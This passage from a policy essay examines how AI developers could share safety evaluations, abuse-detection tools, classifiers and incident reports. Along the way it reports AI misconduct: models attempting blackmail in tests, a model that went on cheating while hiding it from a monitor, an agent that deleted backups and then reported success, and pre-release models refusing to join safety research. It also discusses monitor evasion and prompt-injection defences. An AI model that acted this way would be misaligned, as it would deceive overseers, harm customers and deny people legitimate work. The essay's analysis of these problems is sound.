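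A grade covers only the exact system tested. If a developer later rewrites its chatbot's background instructions, MLCommons treats the chatbot as a different system. Customers who see "Very Good" in an advertisement would need to check that they are buying the version that received that grade.

### What government institutes found

Government AI institutes have also had trouble making results comparable, even though they don't compete for customers. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in a joint trial. A larger group then tested two openly available models in ten languages, from French to Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Both people and an AI judge graded the answers.

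The AI judge's reliability varied by language and category, so a difference between two languages could come from the judge as well as from the model. The institutes concluded that translators should adapt prompts to local culture, and that testers should check the judge's instructions and give human graders clearer guidance. A third exercise, in 2025, examined AI agents. Because testing agents was so new, the participants focused more on problems with the method than on the scores.

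These exercises suggest that companies should agree on methods before they exchange results. A score alone is not very useful, but if OpenAI sent Anthropic the full logs behind it, Anthropic would also learn much more about how OpenAI's model behaves.

### When a score rises and behaviour doesn't

OpenTitan and Caliptra remain secure after their designs are published because an attacker who has the design still doesn't have the secret keys. But a published AI test can become less accurate once developers train their models on it.

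Suppose a test contains 1,000 requests for dangerous help, and a model refuses 80% of them. The company then trains a new version on web pages that happen to include 300 of the requests along with suitable refusals. The new version refuses all 300 but still refuses only 80% of the other 700, which is 560. Its score is

(300 + 560) ÷ 1,000 = 86%.

The number of failures on the test has dropped from 200 to 140, so the company could honestly report a 30% reduction. But someone who words a dangerous request differently from the test will get help as often as before. A competitor whose model had really improved, from 80% to 83%, would rank lower.

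The score can rise even if nobody trains on the questions. Suppose a company makes ten versions of a model, each of which would refuse 80% of requests in the long run, and tests each on 100 requests. Chance typically moves each score by about 4 percentage points, since √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04. If the results are independent, the best of the ten will score about 86% on average. If the company releases that version, it will usually report an improvement even though the version is no better than the others.

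Measurements show that contamination is a real problem, though its size varies considerably. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new questions to match a well-known set of primary-school mathematics problems. Some models did up to about 8 percentage points worse on the new questions, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of contamination. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, partly because leading models could reproduce some of its published problems or solutions from memory.

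Both examples concern ability, where a wrong answer is usually easy to recognise. Contamination may be harder to notice in an alignment evaluation. A model that has memorised the right response to a story about blackmail gets the same result as one that would behave well in any similar situation. Testers can change the names, the company and the threat, but the model may still give the memorised response because the plot is the same.

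### Three ways to protect a test

Keeping some questions hidden makes contamination easier to detect. In the example above, 1,000 hidden requests would still give a score of about 80%, and the six-point gap would be hard to explain by chance. With only 100, chance could produce a gap that size fairly often. A hidden set therefore has to be large. Outsiders also can't check it for bad questions, as they can with a public set.

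Sending hidden questions to a model on the developer's servers also exposes them to the developer, which could have the whole set after one test if it kept its logs. Assuming each prompt cost $10 to replace, a new set of 12,000 would cost $120,000. If the model is openly available, the tester can avoid this leak by running the model on its own computers. For other models, the tester has to trust the developer's promise not to keep the questions, or persuade the developer to hand over the model, which is a far more valuable secret than the test.

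A neutral host can hold the questions and run the tests, so competitors don't have to show them to each other. Government institutes already do some of this. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, although the pre-release Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to take part in the research. Anthropic gave the British institute a kind of access that its proposed agreement with OpenAI would have excluded. The institute doesn't sell a competing model, so it has less commercial use for what it learns.

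A host needs expert staff and independent funding. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, despite doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning an industry body that could become such a host. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they hoped to launch it by early 2027. They based it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release and certify outside auditors. 李 reported in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the planners had not decided whether the body should run tests itself. Some thought that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, might lack resources.

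The same report describes concern that the body could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models. The danger is greater than with Caliptra's trademark. A chip maker that fails Caliptra's audit can still sell its chip without the name, but an AI company might be unable to find customers if its largest competitors' organisation called its model unsafe.

If testers generate new questions for each test, they don't have to keep a fixed set secret. In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic used AI agents to produce thousands of simulated interactions, and anyone can now use a similar method through Petri. But new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones. If a model scores 80% in January and its successor scores 86% on a different set in June, the June questions may just have been easier. Testers can run both models on the June set, but this roughly doubles the number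 of runs and works only if the January model is still available. They also need people to check that the new questions make sense.

Most shared tests would probably work best with a mix of public and private material. Companies could publish the rules and some examples so that outsiders can criticise them. A host could generate new questions for each round, keep them private until the round ends, and then publish them, when revealing them would do much less harm.

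### Results that embarrass the company that shares them

These measures make results more accurate but don't give companies a reason to publish them. A company may look generous for sharing test software, but it may lose customers if it shares a bad result.

In principle, competition could force companies to disclose their test results. Suppose three companies' models fail a test 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, and customers assume that any company that publishes nothing has the average rate, about 12%. The two better companies gain by publishing, and customers can then work out that the silent company is the worst.

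This argument depends on customers caring about the result, trusting it, and knowing that the third company has one. If the company might not have run the test, customers can't infer much from its silence. A company that expects to do badly therefore has a reason not to take part, and a developer that measures its model carefully can look worse than one that doesn't.

Legal liability adds to the problem. Suppose OpenAI warned Anthropic that a model could be tricked into helping with a cyberattack, and Anthropic released it anyway. A victim's lawyers could use the warning as evidence that Anthropic knew of the risk. Musk has said "the liability in that case would be enormous", and Ehsan argues that a voluntary scheme may therefore be unstable, because companies that stay out avoid creating such a record. But companies already create similar records when they document faults found in their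 own tests. An outside warning may be harder to dismiss, but refusing to look for faults could also count against a company in court.

Ehsan mentions two other possible reasons why the second agreement failed. Tests could reveal where a model's safeguards break, which a company would normally protect as a trade secret. The tester could also use the answers to train a cheaper imitation of the model, a practice called distillation. A promise not to keep the data would help prevent distillation, but the tester's engineers would still remember any weaknesses they had seen.

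The 2025 exercise may have succeeded partly because its results were less embarrassing than they could have been. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the reports came out, and its own report described improvements in sycophancy and resistance to misuse, so the company could present several of the bad results as problems it was already fixing. Waiting until a newer model is out makes publication easier to accept, but it also makes the results much less useful to someone deciding whether to use that model.

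Companies could instead agree on the models, the tests and a publication date before anyone knows the results. They could no longer withdraw after a bad score, and customers would know that a result existed. The planned standards authority could make such an agreement a condition of membership, but its membership rules and enforcement powers were still undecided in September.

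## Shared monitoring tools and incident information

Unlike an evaluation, which testers schedule, a monitoring tool can turn up an embarrassing result at any time, and the record often includes a customer's data. If a tool stops a bank's AI agent from copying customer records to an outside address, AI companies could share the software that checked the agent's commands and the examples used to train it, which might be thousands of commands that people had labelled harmless or harmful. They could also share a report of what the agent tried to do, so that other companies can check whether their own agents do the same.

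Internet companies have more experience with this kind of sharing than AI companies do, because they have pooled fingerprints of illegal images for years.

### Fingerprints of known images

People upload the same pictures of child sexual abuse to many different websites. In 2009 Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed PhotoDNA to recognise them. An ordinary cryptographic fingerprint changes completely when a website shrinks a picture, so PhotoDNA uses one that changes only slightly:

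1. It converts the picture to black and white and a standard size.
2. It divides the picture into a grid and measures how the brightness changes within each square.
3. It stores the measurements as a list of numbers, which is the fingerprint.
4. It compares this list with the fingerprints of known abuse images and reports a match if the difference is small enough.

Suppose the fingerprint of a known image is 10, 40, 25 and that of an upload is 11, 39, 25. The squared differences add up to 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the upload is probably a copy. An unrelated photograph with the fingerprint 30, 5, 60 would give a total of 2,850. Real fingerprints are much longer, and whoever sets the threshold for a match has to balance missed copies against false matches.

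Companies share digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images because they can't legally share the images themselves. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, keeps a list of these fingerprints, as does the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. Microsoft lets approved organisations use PhotoDNA, its fingerprinting tool, for free. US law requires companies to report any abuse images they find to NCMEC, but not to search for them. Few companies would want to be the only one able to find such images, so rivalry does little to discourage sharing.

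Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube applied the same idea to terrorist material. In 2017 they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which later became an independent nonprofit. Members add fingerprints of images and videos to a shared database, and each member decides under its own rules whether to remove a match. The database held more than 300,000 fingerprints by mid-2020. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in a day and shared fingerprints of more than 800 visibly different versions.

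Terrorist material is harder to classify than child abuse images, which are illegal whoever posts them. A video of an execution may be propaganda on one account and evidence of a war crime on another, but its fingerprint is the same on both. If one company adds a wrong entry to GIFCT's shared database, every member that relies on the database may repeat the mistake. Outsiders can't check the pictures behind the fingerprints for mistakes, and a person whose video is removed may never learn that the database was the reason. The legal scholar evelyn douek has called such arrangements "content cartels". GIFCT has an advisory committee that includes officials and academics, but technology companies make up its board.

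### ROOST and its free tools

Large companies mostly built safety tools for themselves, and smaller ones had to buy tools or do without. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit launched in Paris in February 2025, tries to change this by giving safety tools away. Its launch announcement lists Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox among the founding partners, along with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several foundations.

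The partners raised more than $27 million, according to Bloomberg's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025). McKay, in *Google, OpenAI, Roblox, and Discord Form Child Safety Group*, reports that the money is for the first four years, or nearly $7 million a year. Discord runs a chat service and Roblox runs a gaming platform, so neither loses sales when a small competitor gets free safety software.

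| ROOST project | What it does | Known users |
|---|---|---|
| Osprey | Applies a platform's rules to activity as it happens | Bluesky, Discord, Matrix |
| Coop | Gives human reviewers a queue of flagged material and sends reports to NCMEC | Notion, Kyodo |
| Model Community | Collects open safety models and advice on using them | Not clear |

Coop started as a commercial product called Cove. ROOST bought the technology in July 2025 and spent several months rebuilding it so that other organisations could run it on their own computers. ROOST released a first version in February 2026 and version 1.0 in June. By November more than 50 people had contributed to Coop, according to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026).

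Kyodo, a messaging platform with a small team, pays $260 a month to run Coop, 60% less than the alternatives would have cost. In its first two weeks, Coop caught 19 threats to child safety that Kyodo would otherwise have missed, according to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026). These results are encouraging, but they come from the organisation that makes Coop, and they don't include the number of threats it missed or innocent messages it flagged. An unnamed organisation with tens of millions of users told ROOST that switching to Coop had cut its safety team's costs by about 95%.

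### Safety classifiers and their accuracy

Fingerprints can match only material that somebody has already identified. To find new material, companies use classifiers, which learn from labelled examples and estimate how likely an image or message is to break a rule. AI companies have released several classifiers that anyone can download. In 2023, Meta published Llama Guard, which checks conversations with chatbots. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies whatever written policy the user gives it. Musubi, a company that makes moderation tools, added a small, fast model called PolicyLM to ROOST's collection in October 2026.

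A classifier's accuracy can vary widely with the material it checks. Meta's researchers scored Llama Guard on a scale that combines how much harmful material it catches with how often its warnings are right, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.945 on Meta's test examples but only 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real messages people had sent to a different chatbot. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-safeguard several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model judged every policy correctly. The larger version did this 46% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) advises companies to test models on their own policies because no single team's tests cover every platform.

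Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. In a test with 1,000 images of each kind, it flags 900 abuse images and 1 innocent image, so over 99% of its flags are right. Now suppose a website receives ten million images, of which 100 show abuse. The classifier catches 90 of them and flags about 10,000 innocent images, so fewer than 1% of its flags are right. Someone has to review every flagged image, so a review tool like Coop can matter as much as the classifier.

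OpenAI released a classifier that detects new child abuse images on 16 November 2026. It's free, but organisations have to apply and show that they can review what it flags and report it to NCMEC. OpenAI also published a description of how it built and tested the classifier. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls this description the first of its kind. OpenAI acknowledges that the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and that nobody has tested it on video.

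Companies can't share the illegal images, so sharing a trained classifier is one of the few ways to share what they have learned from them. Independent testing is also difficult, because few organisations can legally hold the images needed. OpenAI has called for a shared independent benchmark, and ROOST has started its own research into the accuracy of these tools.

### What the Frontier Model Forum exchanges

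The main channel between AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a trade association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. Each of the six members has one employee on the board, and four of these directors work in policy or public affairs. To join, a company has to show that it can develop or widely deploy the most advanced models, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute.

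The forum's revenue is small for an organisation with such rich members. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, about what ISRG spent in 2018. Administration took 42% of spending in the first year and 35% in the second. The forum also manages the separate AI Safety Fund, which awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025.

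In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from advanced AI. The forum had spent about a year settling its scope with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as ways to get round a model's safeguards.
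- **Threats**, such as attempts to break into a model or manipulate it.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or an ability to act autonomously.

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, including to improve systems that detect misuse, unauthorised access and anomalous behaviour. For instance, if OpenAI learns about a weakness in an Anthropic model, it may use the information to strengthen its own monitoring but not to advertise against Anthropic.

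The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged collections of known attacks on safeguards, details of security flaws and improved safety procedures. The forum has used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for requests that could serve either research or an attack. It says the exchanges have led to concrete improvements at member companies but has published no cases or totals. The agreement is also secret, so outsiders can't tell whether or how it is enforced, as a comment on an online forum, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out.

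Some of this secrecy is necessary, because a public list of working attacks would help attackers. But the forum could publish how many warnings members sent, how many led to a repair and how long the repairs took, without describing any attack. Combined figures for all six companies would also reveal little to competitors.

In the most specific exchange to become public, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used the forum to help detect Chinese competitors that train on their models' answers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that such copying is dangerous because it transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). That danger may be real, but the companies would have a strong commercial reason to stop the copying even if it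 weren't.

The forum's information also differs from a shared component in that only members can use it. This makes membership more valuable and reduces free riding, but it leaves out developers such as SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies. The forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies. Wider sharing would weaken one reason to join, but it would protect more people, because someone OpenAI blocks can switch to a company that never received the warning.

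### Warnings to rivals and reports to governments

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often call "incident sharing." A developer that tells its rivals about a new way criminals misuse chatbots is sharing information. A developer that formally notifies an authority about a serious event is reporting an incident. Incident response includes switching off the affected system and repairing the damage.

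The forum argues that sharing information with other companies should not automatically trigger a duty to report it to an authority, because companies would then tell each other less. It would have companies share near misses voluntarily and file formal reports only for events that meet a clear definition. This is reasonable, since an authority that receives every false alarm may overlook a real emergency. But the arrangement also suits the forum's members, who would decide among themselves what governments learn about near misses. A compromise might be to give the authority regular summaries of near misses and protect companies from penalties for including them.

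Meserole has asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give the government.

On 9 November 2026 France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It commits its signatories to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but in the detailed wording they only "recognize the value" of stronger reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration sets no deadline and doesn't specify who would receive an alert or how quickly a company must send one.

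Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed that day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The statement remained open to new signatories, and the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. That list omits one of the ten companies, Sakana AI, without explanation.

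Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. Amazon isn't listed as either a signatory or a non-signatory, so only three of the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed. Stanciuc also reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. That criticism seems fair for shared alerts, because a company could keep every incident to itself without clearly breaking its promise.

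The declaration proposes that signatories agree on how to classify incidents, which would be useful even without a deadline. ROOST warns that reports of child abuse may rise because more companies have good tools, even if the amount of abuse stays the same. Counts of AI incidents have the same problem. If one developer checks every action its agents take and another checks one in a hundred, the first may report many more incidents even if its agents behave better. A common system would need to record how much each company monitors as well as what it finds.

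The declaration also mentions "AI control incidents" without defining them. The term could cover a model that resists its developer's instructions. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers flaws that compromise a model's "intended functionality", which might include such resistance, but all its examples of such flaws involve people attacking or manipulating a model.

### Monitoring what the model itself does

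Most shared monitoring so far is designed to detect people who misuse a service. Monitoring for an AI model's own unintended behaviour is harder to share, although the difficulty depends on what companies share.

| What companies would share | Misuse by people | Unintended behaviour by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Already common | Possible, with extra work to fit each company's agents |
| Labelled examples | Fingerprints are common, other data mostly restricted | Difficult, because real examples contain customers' data |
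| Reports | Six developers share some privately | Little public evidence of regular sharing |

Meta has already published software that does part of this job. LlamaFirewall, released in 2025, includes a check on whether an agent's actions still match what its user asked for. The check is mainly meant to catch agents diverted from their task by hidden instructions, for example on a web page. In Meta's tests, the complete system reduced the share of diversion attempts that succeeded from 17.6% to 1.75%, but it also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed from 47.7% to 42.7%. These results don't show how well LlamaFirewall would catch a model that misbehaves without outside interference.

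Companies also have less reason to warn each other about their models than about their users. A person whom Anthropic bans for trying to build a weapon may go to OpenAI next, so preventing misuse depends partly on the company with the weakest safeguards. But if Anthropic's agent deletes a customer's backups, OpenAI's customers lose nothing. A report of the deletion would also describe a fault in Anthropic's own product, whereas a misuse report describes a user's bad behaviour.

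This difference is smaller when models share the same faults. In the 2025 tests by Anthropic and OpenAI, every model tried blackmail in some circumstances, so when one developer finds such behaviour in a model, its competitors have good reason to check theirs. A model that escaped its developer's control could also harm people who had never used it. Rivals would then have as much interest in each other's monitoring as they do when the risk is weapons or cyberattacks.

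### Customer data and the need for context

Investigators can often recognise an abuse image without knowing anything about the person who posted it, but they can rarely judge an agent's actions without knowing what its user asked for. An agent that deletes 200 files may be following instructions or destroying evidence of a mistake. To tell the difference, a monitor needs the user's instructions, which may contain medical records or a company's plans.

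Companies can share software without exposing this information, because each can run its own copy, as organisations do with Coop. Sharing labelled examples is harder. A company could remove names and account numbers, but the remaining text might still identify the customer, and removing too much could hide what the agent did wrong. The company could instead recreate the incident with invented files and an invented customer. But the model may behave differently in the recreation, since OpenAI has found large differences between models' behaviour in tests and in real use.

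A company could usually leave customer data out of an urgent warning. A competitor that read "Our agent deleted backups after a failed update, then reported success" would know what to look for and could search its own records, which it already has permission to do. It couldn't train a good classifier on a single sentence, but it might find enough cases of its own to write a test.

### Fitting one monitor to several companies' agents

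A monitor designed for one company's agents may not work on another's, for example if one agent types commands and the other clicks on a screen. Similarly, a classifier trained on Claude's reasoning could be of little use to a company whose models reason in a different style. Developers may also let their own monitors read a model's private reasoning but refuse to show it to competitors.

Llama Guard scored lower on messages from another chatbot, which suggests that shared monitors could have a serious problem with accuracy when companies use them on different agents. A common format for records would help, as it has with Inspect's logs, because companies could at least run the same software. Each company would still have to measure the software's accuracy on its own agents and repeat the measurement after releasing a new model, particularly if models write down less of their reasoning, as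 AISI's work on monitoring suggests they may.

### Paying to run the checks

Companies that develop a monitor together save on engineering, but each still has to pay to run it. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that classifiers meant to block dangerous requests added about 24% to the computing needed to run its model. A company could download a free monitor and then decide it was too expensive to run.

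One way to save money is to let a small model check everything and pass only suspicious actions to a larger one, an approach that Ponak and colleagues' guide covers. Suppose the large monitor would add 20% to an agent's running costs if it checked every action. A small monitor adds 1% and passes on 5% of the actions. The total extra cost is then

1% + 5% × 20% = 2%.

The saving comes with a loss of protection. If the small monitor forwards 70% of harmful actions to the large one, which detects 90% of those, the two together catch 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%, compared with 90% for the large monitor alone. Companies could share measurements of this trade-off without revealing much about their customers, and those measurements would help each company decide how much checking to pay for.

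Agents also act quickly, and a warning is much less useful after an agent has sent the bank's records than before. Checking each action first causes delays that customers may notice, and a developer might worry about losing them to a rival with fewer checks. Shared software alone might therefore not lead companies to monitor equally well. Customers or governments could reduce the pressure to check less by requiring the same minimum level of monitoring from every developer.

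### Whether to publish the monitor

Publishing a monitor lets outsiders find its mistakes, but it also lets people who want to evade it study how it works. Microsoft controls who gets PhotoDNA partly by licensing it, and OpenAI controls who gets its new classifier by approving applicants. The Frontier Model Forum plans to share some tools that it considers too sensitive to publish.

A monitor can also become less reliable if its verdicts influence how developers train the model it watches. In 2025 OpenAI's researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model kept cheating but revealed it less often. A developer that used a shared monitor in training could therefore weaken it for its own models without intending to deceive anyone. Companies that share a monitor could agree to reserve at least one version for checking models and never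 use it in training.

Developers could publish the basic software, the rules it enforces and its measured error rates, and share the sensitive examples and settings only with approved testers. This would give attackers less to study than full publication would. But most of the people a monitor affects would have to trust organisations they didn't choose, which is a problem critics also see in GIFCT's database. That trust would be easier to justify if some of the approved testers didn't depend on AI companies for money.
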